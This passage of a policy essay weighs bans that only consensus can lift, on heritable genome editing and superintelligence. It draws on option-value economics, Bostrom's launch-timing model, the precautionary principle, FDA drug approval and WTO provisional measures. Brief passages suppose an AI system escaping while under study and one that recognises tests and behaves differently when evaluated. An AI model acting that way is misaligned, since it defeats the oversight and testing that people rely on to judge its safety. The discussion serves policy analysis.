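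A chair who judges consensus by counting supporters can err in either direction, as Resnick shows with two examples. If 100 engineers approve a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone addresses the warning. If a handful of active experts have already answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague recruits 100 people to repeat it, the chair may still declare rough consensus unless the recruits can explain why the answer was wrong.

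Rough consensus could be a good way to judge the safety of superintelligence. A few researchers would prevent consensus if nobody had answered their argument that developers would lose control, even if hundreds of colleagues had signed a letter of support. The formula for expert votes cannot account for whether an objection has been answered, because it gives every verdict equal weight. Rough consensus also requires active support from the people doing the work, so a proposal that everyone ignored would fail.

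Letting a chair decide whether the group has answered an objection works only if participants trust the chair to recognise a good answer. Engineers can often test whether a protocol congests a network, but no chair could credibly tell the Catholic Church that the group had answered its objection to destroying embryos.

Resnick also rejects agreements in which opponents give up from exhaustion or each side drops its objection in return for a favour. A bargain that allowed gene editing for serious disease and firmly banned enhancement might fail this test. Engineers have good reason to be strict, because a flaw in a protocol remains after everyone has agreed to ignore it, but in a moral dispute such a bargain may be the best settlement available.

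### Baylis's test

Erler reports that for Baylis, in her book *Altered Inheritance*, consensus requires two things of people who still disagree with a decision. They must recognise that they have been adequately heard, and they must be able to stop opposing the decision without feeling morally compromised. This standard is closer to an absence of objections than to active agreement, but the dissenters themselves judge whether it has been met.

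In her 2017 article, Baylis suggested learning from communities that decide by consensus, and took two of her examples from the philosopher John Beatty. The Quakers distinguish unity from unanimity, so members can accept that the meeting is moving in a direction they would not have chosen. The Navajo, in Beatty's account, discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their case worth pressing. A women's peace camp considered consensus reached when nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

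The standards in these examples differ. The peace camp requires only that people be heard, so a person could be heard and still oppose the decision. Opponents who stop because arguing is no longer worthwhile may have been persuaded to let the matter rest, or they may be worn out. Resnick would not accept exhaustion as consensus, and Baylis's own definition should also exclude it if the opponents feel they have betrayed their principles. All three communities are also small compared with a country, and their members have more in common than a country's citizens do.

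Her test, applied to a whole country, could be easier to meet than a high threshold of approval. Suppose 66% of the public approve of editing a gene for a fatal disease, and another 20% don't approve but could live with it. Then 86% accept the decision, although it would fail a vote that required three-quarters approval. Pollsters usually ask whether people approve of a use of gene editing. To apply her test, they would also have to ask opponents whether they could stop opposing it if the decision went against them.

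Some people who object to editing on principle could still agree to legalise it. A doctor who thinks it is wrong might accept a law that let doctors refuse to take part, and a taxpayer might accept one that barred public funding. These concessions help people who mainly want to avoid doing wrong themselves, but not someone who believes that discarding an embryo kills a person, since that objector would be standing aside while others were killed. People who fear a new eugenics might be reassured by strict limits and better support for disabled people, unless they consider even the first permitted edit eugenics.

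Such exemptions would do little for opponents of superintelligence, who would have to live with its effects anyway.

Erler is probably right that committed opponents of heritable editing could not all stand down, but a broad consensus could survive a few holdouts, though it is hard to say how many. If every refusal counts, each dissenter has the veto that Erler describes. If refusals count only in large numbers, the country needs a threshold after all, and people who want to keep the ban have a reason to say they would feel compromised even if they wouldn't.

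### What scientists would have to agree on

When critics accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus, some meant a consensus among governments, others one among scientists, and others the societal consensus demanded in 2015, according to Baylis in Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists had reached no clear agreement. Some favoured a moratorium and others a way forward, and British scientists had already persuaded their government to permit mitochondrial donation, which makes a different kind of heritable change.

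A few weeks after the 2018 summit, the presidents of two American academies and a Chinese one called for a broad scientific consensus. As Baylis noted, they wanted agreement on the criteria for going ahead, not on whether to go ahead at all. Scientists who think nobody should edit embryos for reproduction could help write good criteria, and others might then cite their agreement on the criteria as support for a practice those scientists reject.

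Even a consensus limited to safety would involve values, because, as Erler points out, deciding what is "safe enough" requires a value judgment as well as data. Scientists might agree that one edited child in 200 would suffer a harmful unintended change, yet disagree about whether parents should be allowed to take that risk. A ban could separate the two questions by having scientists estimate the risk and a legislature set the acceptable level in advance.

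Somebody must also decide who counts as a scientist. People who think a technology is wrong or too dangerous may avoid working on it, so a poll of those who build it would probably find more confidence than a poll of the wider profession. People who study its dangers may have chosen that work because they were already worried. With superintelligence, the researchers who know most about an unreleased system usually work for the company that wants to release it. Independent experts have less of a stake but may know little about the system unless the company has to let them examine it.

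How one counts silence also affects measures of scientific agreement. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About a third agreed that humans were causing global warming, fewer than 1% rejected this, and two-thirds took no position. Counting only the abstracts that took a position raises the share that agreed from about a third to about 97%. Silence was weak evidence of doubt here, since scientists seldom restate what their colleagues take for granted. In papers on a new technology, silence about safety may only mean that nobody has tested whether the technology is safe.

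The Statement's wording is especially demanding because it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". To agree, they must predict how particular people will behave as well as how a machine will work. Engineers can vouch for a bridge before anyone builds it because they know the materials and have seen many similar bridges, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Even with a bridge, engineers still need inspectors to check that the builder follows the plans.

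Scientists who had not seen the finished system might still agree on a conditional claim, for example that a system built by a given method and able to pass given tests would have less than a stated chance of escaping human control. Inspectors would then check whether the developer had used the method and whether the system had passed the tests. The scientists would need good evidence that results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Without it, they would have to say they don't know. If consensus required only that nobody object, that answer could be mistaken for consent, so the Statement's scientific condition makes sense only if it requires active agreement.

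## What irreversibility does and does not justify

A ban that only consensus can lift delays the technology, perhaps for a long time, however a society defines consensus. Defenders can argue that the delay is worthwhile because people may learn something that they could no longer act on after an irreversible step. Economists have analysed this argument since 1974. Their results support waiting to learn, but give much less support to a ban that nobody can lift once the learning is done.

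### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop land. Nobody can restore a wild valley after a developer has built over it, but a valley left alone this year can still be built on next year. In the meantime, people may discover more about what the valley is worth, for example by finding that a plant there has medical uses. A planner who ignores this possibility will be too ready to build. Arrow and Fisher called the value this planner leaves out quasi-option value. One can treat it as a tax on building now, set high enough to correct the planner's mistake. The economist Claude Henry made much the same argument that year.

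Suppose that releasing a new technology now would gain 100 with probability 0.9 and lose 800 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release. Suppose also that waiting one period reduces the value of any later outcome by a tenth. If people learn nothing while they wait, they face the same gamble later, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they learn whether the technology is safe, they release it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. The difference, 72, is the quasi-option value.

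*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the exact rule. Quasi-option value is *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0), the value of not acting yet for someone who expects to learn minus its value for someone who does not. Acting now is best only if its expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything (9 here). Release would therefore have to be worth more than 81, not just more than zero.

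Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished quasi-option value, which is the value of information to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step, from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, defined a slightly different option value as the best an investor can do when free to wait, minus the best the same investor could do if the choice were now or never. In the example that is 81 − 10 = 71. This differs from the quasi-option value by one because waiting without learning would itself reduce the payoff by one.

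Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that the two concepts of option value were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that they are not. More important for bans, Fisher also observed that postponing a decision is valuable only to someone who will learn by waiting and be free to act on what they learn.

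### What a consensus rule does to that value

Under a ban that needs consensus to end, researchers may learn that a technology is safe and still be unable to release it. Let λ be the chance that research under the ban reveals whether the technology is safe, and *r* the chance that society releases it if researchers find it safe. If it can't be released any other way, the ban is worth 81λ*r*. That beats immediate release only if λ*r* is above 10/81, or about 0.12. If the research has an even chance of success, *r* must be above about one quarter. If *r* is zero, the ban is worth nothing however good the research is, because society can never use the option to release the technology.

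When λ is 0.5, letting a regulator wait one period and then decide freely is worth 45. A ban that always ends when researchers find the technology safe is worth 40.5, so requiring that finding before release lowers the value by 4.5. If the chance of release after such a finding falls to one quarter, the value drops to about 10. Most of the loss therefore comes from keeping the ban after researchers find the technology safe, rather than from requiring that finding before release.

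This calculation understates the ban's value by giving it only one chance to end. Suppose instead that each period brings a chance *h* that researchers settle the question and society acts on the answer. The ban is then worth 81*h*/(0.1 + 0.9*h*), which is zero if the ban can never end but exceeds the value of immediate release whenever *h* is above 1/72, or about 1.4% per period.

But waiting has this value only if the technology can be released later. If there is a 90% probability that some group with a veto will never consent, the ban is worth at most a tenth of 81, or 8.1, which is less than the 10 from immediate release. The economic case for a consensus rule therefore depends on whether evidence would persuade the objectors.

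The evidence does not need to be conclusive either. Suppose researchers have a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the technology is safe or dangerous. If society waits one period and releases the technology only if it passes, waiting is worth about 66. A rule that ignored everything short of proof would lose that value.

### How great the danger must be

If the chance of danger rises from 0.1 to 0.2, immediate release is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 800 = −80. A ban that nobody ever lifts is worth zero, so even that is better than release. The next table shows how the comparison changes with the chance of danger.

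| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Value of releasing it now | Value of waiting one period and learning the truth | λ*r* above which the ban beats release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 89 | Not possible |
| 5% | 55 | 86 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 10 | 81 | 0.12 |
| 20% | −80 | 72 | 0 |

With these stakes, release is better than a permanent ban if the risk is below one in nine, or about 11%. If the risk is below about 1.2%, release is better even than waiting for a certain answer. Between those figures, release is better than a ban that people cannot lift but worse than one they can.

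The first figure is the danger that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would accept, and the second is the danger that is acceptable when one more period of research would settle the matter. The prospect of learning therefore makes the acceptable danger about nine times smaller. This is a strong argument for caution, but unlike the argument from ruin, it has a limit. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher never opposed all irreversible actions. They wrote that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken", only that it reduces the benefits to be weighed against the costs.

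Both figures fall as the stakes rise. If the loss were 1,000 times the gain, waiting one period for a certain answer would be worthwhile at any danger above about 0.01%, and a permanent ban would be better than release above about 0.1%. Ball's estimate of the danger from AI, 0.01%, would then be almost exactly at the first of these thresholds. Tegmark's estimate of 90% would justify a ban with no way to lift it. He would still have a reason to want a way to lift it, since a permanent ban gives up whatever a safe superintelligence could offer.

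### When expecting to learn is a reason to act

The prospect of learning more always favours waiting if people must choose between acting fully and not acting at all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this but thought the case too simple to be of much interest. He then studied choices of degree. A planner who can pave farmland but cannot turn roads back into fields will pave less if better information is on its way. But a person deciding how much to spend and how much to save may not spend less, even though they cannot save money they have already spent. They might feel able to save less if they expect to know soon which investments will pay.

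The prospect of learning more can also give a firm a reason to commit more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, revisit Epstein's example of a firm that must buy its machinery now but can hire workers after it learns more about the price of its product. The prospect of learning leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, but the firm may buy more if they can't, because it will need the machines to profit from a high price.

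Narain and her co-authors think such exceptions are uncommon. They show that some conditions other economists had treated as necessary for the irreversibility effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. Their later paper, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, shows that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

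Deciding whether to permit one use of genome editing is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case. Deciding how many uses to permit, or how capable an AI system may be, is a matter of degree, and there is no general theorem that the prospect of learning justifies permitting less. The example of the firm also suggests a reason to prepare during a ban. A country that has trained embryologists or AI inspectors can respond to good news sooner, and it can train them without releasing anything.

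### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The argument so far has assumed that information arrives while people wait. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people learn only by going ahead. A company learns whether there is oil under the seabed off California by drilling exploratory wells, whereas biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. If information comes only from use, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some use. How much stronger the case becomes depends on how large a first step people must take before they learn anything.

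Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was usually the better description of environmental problems. Heritable genome editing involves both independent and dependent learning. Laboratory research can show how often the method makes unintended changes to an embryo's DNA, but harms that appear in middle age could be observed only after decades of clinical use. If a ban on clinical use can be lifted only with evidence about those harms, λ is zero.

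A small trial can solve this problem if its harms stay small. In the first example, the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a trial exposes 1% of the population to its benefits and harms, and shows after one period whether it is safe. Running the trial and then releasing the technology if it is safe is worth about 80, nearly as much as learning by waiting. But if the trial itself could cause the entire loss of 800, the same plan is worth only about 1, because the trial delays most of the gains without avoiding any of the danger.

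Many supporters of a ban fear that superintelligence would be irreversible. The case for a ban then depends largely on whether researchers can build a system and study it safely before they release it.

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress until a sufficiently capable system exists. He expects progress to speed up greatly for some weeks or months after that, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with the work. He thinks progress will then stay fast for perhaps another year before slowing down. He therefore recommends building the system quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

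If he is right, what a ban forbids matters a great deal. A ban on deployment would still allow the most productive research, while a ban on development, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands, would prevent it. But his model places the whole risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch. If a system could escape while researchers were studying it, building it would already be dangerous, and the period of fast learning would come too late.

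### Losses on both sides

A ban can also have irreversible effects. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes this problem in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and may permanently damage ecosystems, which is a reason to cut emissions before the evidence is complete. But a power company that installs equipment to reduce pollution cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait for better evidence.

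In Pindyck's simplest model, a government should adopt an irreversible policy only when the social cost of pollution reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would justify the policy under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. γ is always above one, and it falls as the future becomes more uncertain, which raises the threshold. If the social cost has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, and the interest rate is 4%, γ is 2, so the social cost must be twice the ordinary level before the government should act.

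Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the effects of irreversible environmental damage and unrecoverable policy costs together. Pindyck summarises the general result as ambiguous: once part of a policy's cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution at the start. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, adds political inflexibility to the costs that make a policy hard to reverse, and reports that the economic effect is often larger than the effect of irreversible environmental damage.

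A consensus condition creates political inflexibility. If a government expects to be unable to lift a ban, adopting it is itself an irreversible step, and the theory that supports caution about releasing a technology also supports caution about banning it. A defender can reply that wrongly releasing the technology would be a much bigger mistake than wrongly banning it, which may well be true for superintelligence but is less clear for genome editing. In either case, making the ban easier to lift would weaken the objection without reducing protection while the danger lasts.

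### The price of delaying superintelligence

Bostrom bases his case against long delays on the people who would die waiting, about 170,000 a day. In his main models, he assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, if the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

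A launch can also be delayed, so he goes on to ask how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ the annual risk after a successful launch, and *s* the rate at which safety research reduces the danger of launching. His formula implies that people should launch when that danger has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*). Below that level, another year of research saves fewer expected years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths during that year.

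If research reduces the danger by a tenth each year, the formula implies that people should launch once the danger falls to about 19%. That takes a little over nine years from 50%, and about eight months from 20%. If research halves the danger each year, people should wait until it falls to about 3%, which takes less than four years even from 50%. Long delays make sense in this model only when the danger starts very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the danger is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

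Most people will think a 19% chance of killing everyone is far too high, but Bostrom counts only people alive now. Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching AGI with other threats to humanity as a whole. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk.

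Suppose other threats carry a 0.1% annual chance of extinction and research still reduces the danger from AI by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then wait until the danger is below about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine. Much of the disagreement about how long a ban should last is therefore about ethics, and more safety data would not settle it.

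Averages also don't show who bears the losses. Under the go-or-never calculation, a launch certain to kill nine people in ten would be better than never launching if the survivors lived 1,400 years, because the average would be 140 years instead of 40. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem but do not remove it. They give extra years less weight in an already long life, which makes waiting more attractive. He also argues that giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would shorten the delay, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

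A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that people would quote the calculation as an argument for speed, even though it leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that his assumptions may form one part of a better overall view. The figures alone therefore cannot justify a launch date.

The paper is more directly useful on how a pause should end. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. Launching early if the tests go well and waiting longer if they go badly works better than any fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if those in charge let the results change their decision. The same is true of *r* in the worked example.

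He also explains how a temporary pause might become permanent without anyone intending it. When the agreed date arrives, the immediate danger may seem more pressing than the distant benefit, so people choose a short delay, and they may do the same at every later date. Or the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and so may each of their successors. He considers a permanent pause more likely under an international prohibition than when a leading company pauses voluntarily, because the company will resume when its rivals catch up.

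The voluntary pause is weak for the same reason. In the worked example, suppose that a careless rival might release a version with a 20% danger while others wait, causing an expected loss of 80. If the chance of the rival doing this is above about 44%, waiting for the truth is no longer better than immediate release. An international ban could reduce that chance, but with a greater risk that the ban never ends.

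### Where to improve a ban

The economics supports a higher bar for release when a mistake would be irreversible, provided that research continues and people can act on what they learn. Because a ban's value depends on λ multiplied by *r*, raising the smaller of the two does more good than raising the larger by the same amount, and better research adds little if nobody expects a favourable result to lift the ban. If research has an even chance of success but society has only a one-in-four chance of acting on a favourable result, adding ten percentage points to the second chance raises the ban's value twice as much as adding ten to the first.

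Making a ban easier to lift also raises the chance of releasing something dangerous by mistake. With λ at 0.5, raising *r* from one quarter to three quarters adds about 20 to the value of the ban. In the original example, this change would be worthwhile even if it let through up to 28% of dangerous technologies. If the loss were 1,000 times the gain, it would be worthwhile only if it let through no more than about one dangerous technology in 440. A country could therefore make a ban on a single medical use easier to lift with fairly ordinary tests, but for a ban on superintelligence it would need tests that almost never pass a dangerous system.

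## Who should have to prove what

Someone has to run such tests, pay for them and decide what counts as a pass. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark said AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Ball answered that every new system of regulation also carries a "high burden of proof". The term covers four questions: who must produce the evidence, who loses if it is inconclusive, how strong it must be, and who pays for it.

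### What a consensus condition leaves open

Who must prove a claim and how strongly they must prove it are separate questions. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who sues for damages must also prove their case, but usually needs to show only that it is more likely true than not. *The precautionary principle and the burden and standard of proof*, a study of environmental cases in European and Dutch courts, also treats the two questions separately.

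A consensus condition makes clear only who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. People are then unlikely to agree, so the ban stays and the developers lose. The condition sets no standard of evidence, because it requires enough people to agree without specifying what should persuade them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also does not specify who should do the research or pay for it.

Without a standard, developers have less reason to do research. Suppose a safety study would cost a company $100 million, and permission to sell its product would be worth $1 billion. The study is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of permission by more than ten percentage points. The company can estimate that increase if it knows what result it needs, but if it expects opponents to ask for more evidence whatever it finds, it may not run the study, and the ban then stays because nobody did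 the research.

Putting the whole burden on the government can be worse. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, describes a 1976 American law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Manufacturers had good reason not to test their products, since a bad result could only hurt them. In 35 years the agency restricted five chemicals under that standard, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market. (Congress strengthened the law in 2016.) Under the slogan "No Data, No Market", the European Union instead required companies to submit safety data for any chemical they made or imported in quantities of ten tons or more.

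### Three versions of precaution

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, but its versions differ on who bears that burden. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, forbids governments to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't require a ban or specify who bears the burden of proof.

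A stronger version dates from 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network brought together scientists, doctors and environmentalists. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It does not specify how strong the proof must be, and it applies to any threat of harm, however small. Sachs, who defends a strong principle, would limit the principle to serious threats. The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people an activity might affect, but it does not require their agreement.

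The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) divides the burden of proof by type of product. Companies must prove the safety of products that need approval before sale, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations have to show the danger. Officials may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. It treated precautionary measures as provisional, lasting while the science is incomplete and the risk seems too high to impose on society, and said officials should review them as knowledge improves.

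The Commission also told officials to take account of credible, reputable scientists who held minority views. A few worried experts could therefore give a government reason to restrict a product. But the Commission gave those experts no power to keep the restriction in force, because it regarded the choice of how much risk to accept as political.

Most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015). Anyone defending a rule that only consensus can lift a ban therefore needs more than the general principle.

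### Whether a strong principle forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version but considers it a truism. He objects that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including regulation", in a passage Sachs quotes at length. Banning genetically modified crops may protect ecosystems, but it may also increase hunger. Long reviews of new medicines protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep some lifesaving drugs from them. If every serious threat must be restricted, and the restriction is itself a serious threat, the principle cannot guide a decision. Sunstein thinks it seems to offer guidance because people notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of going without it. He would instead compare the costs and benefits of each option.

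Sachs replies that American governments have applied strong precaution for decades without paralysis, through licences for medicines, pesticides, nuclear plants and much else. This shows that the principle can work once a legislature has chosen which risks it covers, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's question of how the legislature should choose them. Sachs accepts that the principle cannot govern every risk, and would let a law define the burden of proof as showing that benefits exceed costs.

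In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed applying the precautionary principle only when three conditions, taken from John Rawls, are met. The conditions are that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, that people care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. In such cases, he argued, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He counted only realistic outcomes, so that a far-fetched disaster could not decide the choice.

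Superintelligence plausibly meets two of Gardiner's conditions. Estimates as far apart as Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% suggest that nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable. But it is doubtful that superintelligence meets the condition about gains, because someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about what a safe superintelligence could do.

In a 2015 book on the principle, Daniel Steel added a consistency test: the version someone uses to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. For example, a version that prohibits anything that could plausibly give a child a serious disease rules out heritable editing, which might introduce a harmful mutation, but it also rules out the ban if the ban leads some couples to have children with Huntington's disease. That version therefore can't settle whether to ban editing, and Sunstein's objection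 applies to it.

A version that requires avoiding any plausible cause of human extinction does better. It rules out building an uncontrollable superintelligence, and it rules out the ban only if the ban could cause extinction in a comparably plausible way. Anyone who thinks that only a superintelligence could stop an engineered pandemic would have to support that claim with evidence as good as they demand from the other side.

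### How drug approval answers the four questions

American drug law settles all four questions. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must run and pay for the trials, and it may not sell the medicine if the results are inconclusive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results meet a legal standard, which does not require anyone to show that society agrees.

Tegmark's favourite example is thalidomide, a drug for sleeplessness and morning sickness, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. But FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* records that the company never got permission to sell it in the United States. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births there, compared with more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

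The true history supports his argument better than his figure does. In 1960 the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time staff to review new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). If they did not object to an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey, one of the reviewers, asked for better evidence and then rejected a second set of studies as flawed. She thought the company had not proved the drug safe, not necessarily that it was dangerous. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. Putting the burden of proof on the company had protected American children before anyone at the FDA knew of the danger.

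It did not protect them completely. Some of the 17 births happened because doctors had already handed out samples of the drug for investigation, and others because mothers had obtained it abroad. A ban on sale does little to prevent harm from testing, and that harm matters more if the product is an AI system that might escape.

In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of drugs the FDA hadn't objected to and required companies to show "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. The FDA took this to mean two good clinical trials (STAT, *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Since 1997 the law has also allowed approval after one trial with confirmatory evidence, which can include animal studies or data on similar drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, made this the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

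This change could matter a great deal, because a useless drug with a one in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck has only a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Confirmatory evidence should close some of that gap, though how much depends on its quality. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

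These changes affected only how strong the evidence had to be. Companies still had to produce it, pay for it and accept refusal if it fell short. Because the FDA had stated its standard, critics could say exactly what it had given up. But officials relaxed the standard without a new vote in Congress because, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, the law already allowed it. Someone who fears that a regulator will lift a ban too early has reason to want the standard written into the law itself.

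### What a trial of an AI system would be

Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI". At a public discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, he called for clinical trials before companies deploy AI. Under his plan, a law would list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that the risk of each harm was small enough.

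Ball remarked that this was a licensing system, not the ban in the Statement. He was right that the two differ in an important way. A company could get a licence without public agreement, but the Statement would keep even a system that passed every test off the market until it had strong public buy-in. The comparison with medicines therefore supports the Statement's demand for scientific evidence, but not its demand for public support.

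Ball also objected that regulators do not usually make companies prove a negative. An aircraft maker has to show that its turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, not that its plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that governments care about the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours between failures. He added that the builder of a nuclear reactor must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

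Their accounts fit together, because engineers use evidence about parts to estimate the overall risk. Establishing Tegmark's reactor figure with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 30,000 years of reactor operation without a meltdown, so nobody could do it before building began. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, and they have measured many of those rates. AI researchers cannot yet calculate how a system will behave from what they know of its parts, so they would have to rely more on testing the whole system, as doctors do with a drug.

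A drug trial starts with a few volunteers, and any harm is normally limited to them. Developers could similarly test weaker systems first, then stronger ones on isolated computers, then give a small number of people access. But if a system escaped, the harm would not be limited to the trial. Unlike a drug, an AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. If it did, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, however many tests the system passed.

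Developers also need to build a system before they can test whether it is safe, which is why Ball objected to "until proven safe". He expected that under a ban, one officially approved group would do this building and hold a dangerous monopoly. Drug law avoids part of the problem by letting many companies run supervised trials of products they may not sell. A ban on superintelligence could license several laboratories in the same way, but each laboratory would add another chance for a system to escape.

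Fixed trials can also become outdated. Ball, who wants to reform rather than abolish the FDA, said its methods measure average effects in large groups and work poorly for personalised treatments. An AI regulator could have the same trouble with tests designed for earlier systems. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that he signed the Statement but doesn't love the idea of an FDA-like regulator, though he might accept one if nothing better were possible.

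### Proof or acceptable risk

The phrase "proven safe" makes the standard sound absolute. Hathcock called proof of safety an impossible demand for new foods and ingredients in *The Precautionary Principle* (2000). Hathcock worked for a trade association, but Sachs and the European Commission, who favour precaution, also reject zero risk as a goal.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also disagree about what developers should have to prove. One participant in the exchange that Zvi reproduced said developers could prove a system safe before building it. Zvi signed the Statement but doubts that anyone can prove this. He would require only an acceptable level of risk, because not building superintelligence would also have large downsides.

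Zvi's version is more reasonable, but it needs to specify how much risk is "acceptable". The models of delay discussed earlier gave launch thresholds from about 1% to 19%, depending partly on whether one counted future generations. Two people can sign the same call for safety when one would accept a 1% risk of extinction and the other only 0.01%, and not discover the difference until a developer asks for permission.

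### A duty on the government as well

World trade law puts obligations on governments that restrict things. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, known as the SPS agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. These rules normally need scientific evidence. Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, on four conditions that the European Commission sets out:

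- the relevant scientific information is insufficient;
- the country bases its measure on the pertinent information available;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The country must meet all four. What counts as a reasonable time depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan over its rules for testing imported fruit, partly because Japan had not reviewed them within a reasonable time, although the duty to do so was only about four years old. The Commission believes a government should not be able to excuse long delays by citing a tight budget or other political priorities. A WTO panel later relied on the requirement that evidence be insufficient when it ruled against national bans on genetically modified crops.

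Under Article 5.7, a measure can last as long as the science remains unsettled, but the country imposing it must keep trying to resolve the uncertainty. A consensus condition imposes no such duty, so a government could ban a technology, fund no research on it and cite the lack of evidence to keep the ban indefinitely.

The SPS agreement would not cover a general ban on superintelligence or on editing embryos in clinics, but a law could copy its idea of a provisional measure that comes with a duty to do research. That law would have to settle what happens when a country had good reason to adopt the measure but then refuses to do the research, a question Lang (2008) raised in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*. If the measure becomes unlawful, people may lose their protection because officials neglected the research, but if nothing happens, officials can ignore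 the duty.

### Dividing the burden

A ban could require developers to prove safety and the government to periodically justify keeping the ban. The government would have to show that it had looked at the evidence and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. It would not have to prove the technology dangerous, since that requirement would put the main burden back on the public.

| Question | When a developer seeks permission | When the government keeps the ban |
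|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer, through independent laboratories | The government, in a public report on what is still unknown |
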